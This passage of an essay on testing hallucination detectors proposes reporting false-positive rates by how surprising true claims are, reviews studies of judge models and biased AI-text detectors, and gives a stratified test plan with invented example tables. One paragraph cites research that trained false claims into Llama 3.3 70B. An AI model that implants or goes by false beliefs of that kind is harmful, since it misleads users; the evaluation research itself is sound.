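| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Fill in a structured analysis | 85% | 98% |
| "Some analysts argue" there was no effect | 42% | 31% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points on the counterintuitive cases and 26.7 on the obvious ones. With a plain question, the models were wrong on 30% of the counterintuitive cases and 27% of the obvious ones. With step-by-step reasoning, they were wrong on 16% and 3%. Reasoning therefore reduced errors on both kinds of case, but a much larger share of the remaining errors were on counterintuitive findings. If self-evaluation detectors behave in the same way, more reasoning would lower their false-positive rates in every stratum but increase the ratio between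 the rates for surprising and obvious claims.

This comparison has only eight counterintuitive cases, so a couple of them can change the result. Across all prompts, accuracy was 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on a finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. It averaged about 79% on the other six, better than on the obvious cases. The gun-law finding is also still debated, and the paper acknowledges that some of its answers are.

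GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive three-way questions right, about the same as its 94.3% on all the three-way questions. GPT-4.1 got 43.2% of the counterintuitive ones right, compared with 51.7% overall. The drop in accuracy on counterintuitive questions may therefore shrink as models improve, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

Taking the most common of the ten answers to each question raised accuracy on the counterintuitive three-way questions only from 69% to 71.9%. When the models were wrong, they mostly repeated the same wrong answer, so a sampling detector would have missed many of these errors. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a detector flags a correct answer.

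### Model judges and improbable news

An external checker needs a model that can read evidence without interference from its own expectations. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this. The researchers took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects from Wikipedia-based questions and made altered versions with different names, places or dates. Nine models turned both versions into sentences, and a judge model scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its input.

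A sentence that accurately restates an altered fact from the supplied text is false. To the judge, however, it resembles a surprising truth with good evidence, because the text supports it but may contradict what the judge has learned. A judge that marks such sentences down is likely to mark down real discoveries too.

Kimi K3, the main judge, scored sentences from altered facts 0.049 points lower on average than sentences from real ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with human annotators, scored them 0.177 points lower. The lower scores may be partly correct, because models may write worse sentences from strange inputs. Llama 4 Scout, one of the models that wrote the sentences, received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the real date, despite an instruction to keep every value.

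Human scores help separate the judge's behaviour from the writers' mistakes. On 648 sentences that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than people's by 0.35 points for real facts but by only 0.16 for altered ones, a difference of about 0.19 points in favour of real facts. But when Kochelka and colleagues asked the judges to identify the counterfactual sentences, they could not do so reliably. The judges also did not penalise the sentences they labelled counterfactual more than the annotators did. Something other than disbelief may therefore explain the difference.

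A firm misconception could have a larger effect than this study measured. The study deliberately used local facts, and even the best of the nine writing models correctly classified only 54% of the inputs as real, altered or fictional, where guessing would give about 33%. The models had probably learned too little about many of these facts to have a misconception about them.

A difference in average scores is also weak evidence of how many more sentences would be flagged. An average drop of 0.05 points could come from one sentence in 20 losing a single point, which might not change any verdict, or from one in 80 falling from 5 to 1, which would turn a pass into a flag.

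Recent news is a harder case for a model that checks facts from memory. Slocum and colleagues came across an example in their experiments on training false claims into Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the claims denied real events that happened after the model's original training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Before the experimental training, the model's answers already agreed with these false claims fairly often. Slocum and colleagues explain that they had picked newsworthy events, which tended to be surprising, so it seemed more plausible that the events had not happened.

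This is close to a fact-checker rejecting true but improbable news, but it came about by accident. The model was answering questions rather than checking claims, and had no access to news reports. When asked directly about such events, it declined to answer about half the time, and the reported scores exclude those refusals. There was also no comparison group of unsurprising true events from the same period, so the model's errors could reflect either the improbability of the events or its ignorance of anything recent.

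## Reporting false-positive rates across levels of surprise

### What evaluations report now

Some recent evaluations publish false-positive rates, but only one per detector. Lin and colleagues ran six detectors on the authentic peer reviews in HalluPeer, where experts had found hallucinations in 20 reviews and none in the other 1,141.

| Detector | Sound reviews flagged | False-positive rate | Hallucinated reviews caught (of 20) |
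|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 3 | 0.3% | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 252 | 22.1% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HalluPeer | 264 | 23.1% | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 337 | 29.5% | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 376 | 33.0% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 388 | 34.0% | 14 |

The paper gives counts, so readers can calculate how uncertain the rates are. Claude's false-positive rate is probably between 0.1% and 0.8%, but its recall, which is estimated from 20 reviews, could be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

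The counts don't show what the wrongly flagged reviews had in common. Lin and colleagues inspected 200 flags on a larger set of reviews and confirmed only 11 hallucinations. They noticed that some false positives came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the paper under review, but they didn't count how many. So a detector can flag a review for accurately repeating an extraordinary claim.

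*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) groups its results by domain rather than by level of surprise. The benchmark runs six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models, with 200 answers in each of three domains. It reports AUROC, F1 (which combines precision and recall), precision, recall, calibration error and running time, but not the false-positive rate.

The domain labelled "scientific" consists of TruthfulQA questions, so it is the closest of the three to a set of surprising truths. The models got 93% of those questions wrong, leaving only about 14 correct answers. If a detector flagged 3 of the 14, its false-positive rate would be 21%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 48%. In the commonsense domain, by contrast, only 2.5% of answers were wrong, so the best AUROC there, 0.932, depends on how one method ranked five wrong answers.

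Cherif also found that three of the six methods gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, and reversed those methods' scores before reporting AUROC. A developer using the original scores would, at some thresholds, have flagged a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

Darshan and colleagues split false answers according to whether a model repeats them. They fixed the groups before trying further detection measures and gave an interval for every gap, and both practices would suit a test of surprising truths. They also found that the groups depend on the model. On 181 of the 347 questions that the models LLaDA and Dream both got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's changed, and on 17 the reverse happened. A tester who defines groups by one model's behaviour would have to redo them for the next model, but groups based on people's surprise ratings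 could be kept.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades falsehoods as obvious, moderate or subtle, and pairs them with ungraded true texts. Its main measure is accuracy, with half a point for answering "uncertain". None of these four evaluations sorts true claims by how surprising they are.

### A precedent from AI-text detectors

Developers of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, have already faced this problem in public. A false positive from one of these detectors can lead a school to accuse an honest student of cheating.

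*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these detectors on two sets of human-written essays: 91 from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the American ones. Pooling the two sets would have given a rate of about 34%. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

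Their explanation is that many AI-text detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. A hallucination detector based on token probabilities takes a similar shortcut but penalises unpredictable text, so it may wrongly flag surprising truths.

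To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false-positive rate fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. This is good evidence that word choice matters. However, ChatGPT had written part of each edited essay, so flagging one is not clearly a mistake. The two original groups were also small, and they differed in age and in the task they were set.

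*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells an AI-text detector, responded with its own figures. The company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. If that is right, a tester who ignored length would blame the writer's first language for a difference that appears only in short texts.

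Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%, interval 16% to 33%) and none of the American ones. The gap was smaller than before, and predictability doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with it.

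In Czech, essays by non-native writers were less predictable than those by native schoolchildren, probably because they contained more grammatical errors. None of the three detectors that Al Ali and colleagues tested was consistently biased against the non-native writers.

Their Czech results also show that comparing false-positive rates only by first language can hide a much larger problem with genre. A simple detector that they trained on word frequencies flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, but it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

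Another of their detectors flagged 48% of the non-native essays and 28% of the native ones. They then found an unusual space character in the native files. Replacing it with an ordinary space raised the native rate to 58%, so the apparent bias came from the formatting.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with professionally edited versions, which kept author and topic constant. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, though another table in the paper gives that fall as 13 points. A change in style alone can therefore raise or lower the false-positive rate, depending on the detector. One of the authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

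Four of the 13 detectors flagged at least 99.8% of both versions. Their false-positive rates were nearly equal across the versions, but the detectors were useless, so a report should give the rates themselves as well as the gap between them. For one of the four, the rise from 99.8% to 99.9% was highly significant (*p* < 0.001) because the sample was so large. A reader can therefore learn very little from a *p*-value alone about how much the gap matters.

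### A test plan

A test of hallucination detectors can avoid most of these problems if the tester makes the important choices before seeing any results:

1. Verify each true claim against a primary source, not by a majority vote of annotators.
2. Write a matched falsehood for each truth, meaning a false claim of similar topic, form, length and surprise.
3. Have people score the surprise of every claim before the detector runs, without telling them which claims are true.
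4. Fix the cut-offs between strata.
5. Choose one threshold for the detector, using a separate set of claims, and decide whether an "uncertain" verdict counts as a flag.
6. Run the detector on all the claims and report every stratum, including any in which nothing interesting happened.

The tester should use the same threshold in every stratum, because the purpose is to measure how often the detector flags surprising true claims at the setting users will get. Choosing the threshold from the test results would make the detector look better than it is.

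The test needs to include false claims, because otherwise a detector that never flags anything would do well on it. The false claims need to match the true ones in surprise as well as topic. "Aladdin was Persian" is a poor match for "Aladdin was Chinese", because most people expect it. "Aladdin was Korean" is a better match, since it is false and probably about as unexpected as the truth. A detector that merely penalises surprise will give both claims high scores and fail to tell them apart.

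Matching by topic matters because topic can affect a detector's score more than truth does. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested scores computed from a model's internal states on numerical answers to three kinds of question. When the wrong answers were far off, one score, based on how strongly each token attends to itself, had an AUROC of 0.86 for multiplication, 0.75 for dates in history and 0.65 for counting words. When the three kinds were pooled, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

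They then compared each answer's score with the scores of six copies in which the number was raised or lowered by 1, 2 or 5. For wrong answers that were only slightly off, this raised the pooled AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.89. The answers all followed a fixed template, so the gain would probably be smaller for real claims. A tester can apply the same idea to matched pairs by reporting how often the detector scores the false claim higher than the true one.

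The detector shouldn't see both members of a pair together, because it could then infer that one must be wrong. Qiu and colleagues prevent this in their smaller evaluation set by never including both a true text and its altered version.

### A worked table

Suppose a tester has 200 true claims and 200 matched falsehoods in each of three strata. All the figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

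| Stratum | Truths flagged (of 200) | False-positive rate | Falsehoods missed (of 200) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 3% (1.4–6.4) | 90 | 45% (38.3–51.9) |
| Middle | 18 | 9% (5.8–13.8) | 51 | 25.5% (20.0–32.0) |
| Surprising | 60 | 30% (24.1–36.7) | 14 | 7% (4.2–11.4) |

Across all levels of surprise combined, the detector flags 84 of 600 true claims, or 14%, but it is ten times as likely to flag a surprising true claim as an ordinary one.

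The detector catches far more of the surprising falsehoods than of the ordinary ones. These figures fit a detector that separates truth from falsehood equally well in each stratum (an AUROC of about 0.92) but gives higher scores to everything surprising, rather than one that gets worse as claims get more surprising. If it had missed 45% of falsehoods in the surprising stratum too, the likely problem would be weaker evidence, and moving the threshold would help little.

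The intervals use Wilson's formula. For a measured rate *p* among *n* claims, the ends of the interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The better-known formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for low rates. If a detector flagged none of 200 true claims, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly. Wilson's formula would give 0% to 1.9%.

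Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is real. The intervals for the ordinary and middle strata overlap between 5.8% and 6.4%, but the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, which excludes zero. The tester should therefore give an interval for each difference that the report relies on. The difference between the surprising and ordinary strata is 27 points, with an interval from about 20 to 34.

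All these intervals assume that the claims are independent. If the tester takes several claims from each article, a detector that misreads one of them may well misread the others. With five claims per article and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 200 claims carry about as much information as 111 independent ones:

200 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) = 111

The report should also include a calibration check for each stratum, done after the tester reweights the test set, which is half false, to a realistic base rate. If 80% of surprising claims are false in practice, each surprising falsehood should count four times as much as each surprising truth. A few broad bands of stated probability are better than many narrow ones, because even before reweighting, a band with 40 claims has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

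### How many truths a stratum needs

The number depends on the difference that the tester wants to detect. To distinguish false-positive rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, each stratum needs

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

truths, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

| Rates to tell apart | Truths needed in each stratum |
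|---|---|
| 3% and 30% | about 30 |
| 5% and 10% | about 435 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

A test with 200 truths per stratum would easily detect the large gap in the worked table. But it would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, even though a detector with those rates would raise false alarms twice as often on surprising truths. If a small test finds no significant difference, the tester should report the interval rather than conclude that the rates are equal.

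Verified surprising truths are scarce, and few testers will have 435 of them, so it often makes sense to use two strata instead of three. Adding more ordinary truths also helps, but only up to a point. With 200 surprising truths, a false-positive rate of 10% on them would have a margin of error of about 4 points, however many ordinary truths are tested.

### Fitting a curve instead

Strata are easy to read, but they treat a claim just above a cut-off as completely different from one just below it. A logistic regression uses each claim's own surprise score and estimates how the odds of a flag change as surprise rises. If the strata in the worked table centred on ratings of 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, the fitted curve would be roughly

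log-odds of a flag = −4.97 + 0.68 × surprise rating

Each extra point of surprise then roughly doubles the odds that the detector flags a true claim. The curve gives false-positive rates of about 3%, 10% and 29% at the centres of the three strata, close to the measured rates. It also shows variation within a stratum, since the rate is 17% at a rating of 5 and 45% at a rating of 7, and both ratings could fall in the surprising stratum.

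A straight line in log-odds can only rise or fall steadily, so it cannot show a false-positive rate that rises with surprise and then drops. This could happen if the claims with the highest ratings are mostly famous oddities, such as the slow rotation of Venus, which many detectors would pass. A tester who fits a curve should therefore also publish the rate for each stratum, or use a more flexible curve and show the underlying points.

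Noise in the surprise scores lowers the measured slope. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the detector, the measured slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the scores. In the estimate based on Fischhoff's data, ten raters gave a reliability of about 0.81. A measured slope of 0.68 would then correspond to a true slope of about 0.84, which means each point of surprise would multiply the odds by 2.3. With a single rater, whose reliability was about 0.3, the tester would measure a slope of only 0.25 and might conclude that surprise hardly mattered.

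Noise in the surprise scores also shrinks the gap between strata. If a fifth of the claims in each stratum belonged in the other, the measured false-positive rates in the worked table would be 8.4% for ordinary claims and 24.6% for surprising ones, and the gap would shrink from 27 points to 16. But if the scores come from a language model whose probabilities resemble the detector's, their errors are related to the detector's errors and can exaggerate the gap instead.

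### Topic, length and the deployment mix

Surprising claims may differ from ordinary ones in other ways that affect the detector. Suppose a detector flags 20% of medical truths and 5% of geographical ones, however surprising they are. If 160 of the 200 surprising truths are medical, compared with 40 of the 200 ordinary ones, and the rest are geographical, the false-positive rates will be 17% for surprising truths and 8% for ordinary ones, even though surprise has no effect.

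The best protection is to match the claims carefully when choosing them. The tester can also add topic and length to the regression, which then estimates the effect of surprise among claims of the same topic and length. This works only if surprising and ordinary claims share some topics. If every surprising claim were medical and every ordinary one geographical, no calculation could separate the effect of surprise from the effect of topic. Formatting should be checked too, as the space character in the Czech essays shows.

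The main result should not adjust for surprisal. A detector that reads token probabilities may flag surprising truths because their wording is improbable. Adding surprisal to the regression could then make the effect of people's surprise disappear, even though readers would still see the false alarms. A separate analysis that includes surprisal helps to explain why the detector flags surprising truths.

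The worked table also has equal numbers of truths in each stratum, which no real chatbot produces. To estimate the pooled rate that users will see, the tester weights each stratum by its share of the true claims in deployment. If 85% of those are ordinary, 12% are in the middle stratum and 3% are surprising, the calculation is

0.85 × 3% + 0.12 × 9% + 0.03 × 30% = 4.5%

The shares have to come from scoring a random sample of the chatbot's output. Because they will change with the users and the model, the report should give the rate for each stratum as well as the weighted rate, so readers can apply their own weights.

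The report should also give the share of flags in each stratum that are wrong, using the base rates of false claims in deployment. If 2% of ordinary claims and 40% of surprising ones are false, about 73% of the example detector's flags on ordinary claims would be wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on surprising claims. Developers who report only this share or only the false-positive rate can choose which kind of claim the detector appears biased against.

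### More than one surprise score

People's ratings and surprisal often disagree about which claims are surprising, so reporting results under both is useful. Suppose the same 600 true claims are sorted by surprisal into three strata of 200, and the detector flags 16, 24 and 44 of them. The false-positive rates are 8%, 12% and 22%, compared with 3%, 9% and 30% under people's ratings. The steeper rise under people's ratings would suggest that the detector responds more to what readers find unexpected than to improbable wording, provided the two scores are about equally reliable.

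The tester should name one score as the main one in advance. Otherwise, with four scores to choose from, the tester could publish whichever shows the largest or smallest gap. If four independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is 19%. Park and colleagues, who also made many comparisons, used standard corrections for this. Publishing each claim with its surprise scores, its label and the detector's score would let others repeat the analysis with a different main score.

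### What it costs to lower the rate

If a test shows that a detector flags too many surprising truths, the developer can correct the detector's probabilities or give surprising claims a more lenient threshold. Both changes let more falsehoods through, but one lets through far more than the other.

The figures below are for the invented detector that counted surprise twice. They cover a stratum of 1,000 surprising claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false.

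| Detector | Truths flagged (of 200) | Falsehoods missed (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts surprise twice | 130 | 7 |
| Corrected probabilities | 76 | 36 |
| Corrected, with a threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate | 10 | 289 |

Correcting the probabilities prevents 54 false positives but makes the detector miss 29 more false claims, a tradeoff most developers would accept. Moving the threshold until the detector flags only 5% of surprising true claims prevents another 66 false positives but makes it miss another 253 false claims, nearly four for each false positive prevented.

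How many falsehoods a lenient threshold lets through depends on the base rate of falsehoods among surprising claims. If only 20% of surprising claims were false, the detector would already flag few true ones at a threshold of one half, and a lenient threshold would let through far fewer falsehoods. A developer who hasn't measured the base rate can't know which situation applies.

Separate thresholds are also hard to apply, because people can't rate how surprising each claim is as it arrives. The detector would have to use surprisal or another automatic estimate, which may match people's judgements poorly. Claims placed in the wrong stratum would then get the wrong threshold. The lenient threshold would also apply to a chatbot's most surprising fabrications, which may be the falsehoods users most need to be warned about.

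Multicalibration is a more thorough way of correcting the probabilities. It requires the detector's stated chances to be accurate within many overlapping groups at once, such as surprising claims, medical claims, short claims and surprising medical claims. A simple version works as follows:

1. Find a group and a band of stated probabilities in which the average stated chance of falsehood differs noticeably from the share of claims that are false.
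2. Shift the stated chances of those claims by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The process has to end, because each correction makes the detector more accurate on the data used to make it. If a correction moves a fraction *w* of the claims by *d*, the average squared error falls by at least *w* × *d*². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so a developer who corrects only groups with at least 2% of the claims and a difference of at least 0.1 will make at most 5,000 corrections.

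Multicalibration would correct a detector that counts surprise twice, even if it does so only for medical claims. But it doesn't guarantee equal false-positive rates, because base rates still differ between strata, so it will disappoint developers who want equal rates. Developers who mainly want calibrated probabilities will probably prefer it to separate thresholds.

It also needs a lot of data. Three levels of surprise, five topics and ten probability bands make 150 combinations, so 100 claims in each would mean 15,000 verified claims. If annotators have labelled surprising truths as false, the correction will also train the detector to reject them with more confidence.

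A third option is to check flagged surprising claims again before showing a warning. Lin and colleagues suggest something similar for peer reviews, where their detector screens first and a person or a stronger model makes the final decision. Suppose a second check upholds 95% of the correct flags on surprising claims but only 20% of the wrong ones. For the corrected detector in the table, this would reduce the truths flagged from 76 to 15 but increase the falsehoods missed from 36 to 74.

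That is a much better trade-off than the lenient threshold, though it means checking 840 of the 1,000 claims twice. It also assumes that the second check doesn't share the detector's mistakes. Another language model may well have learned the same misconceptions, so the second check should rely on new evidence, not just another model's opinion.
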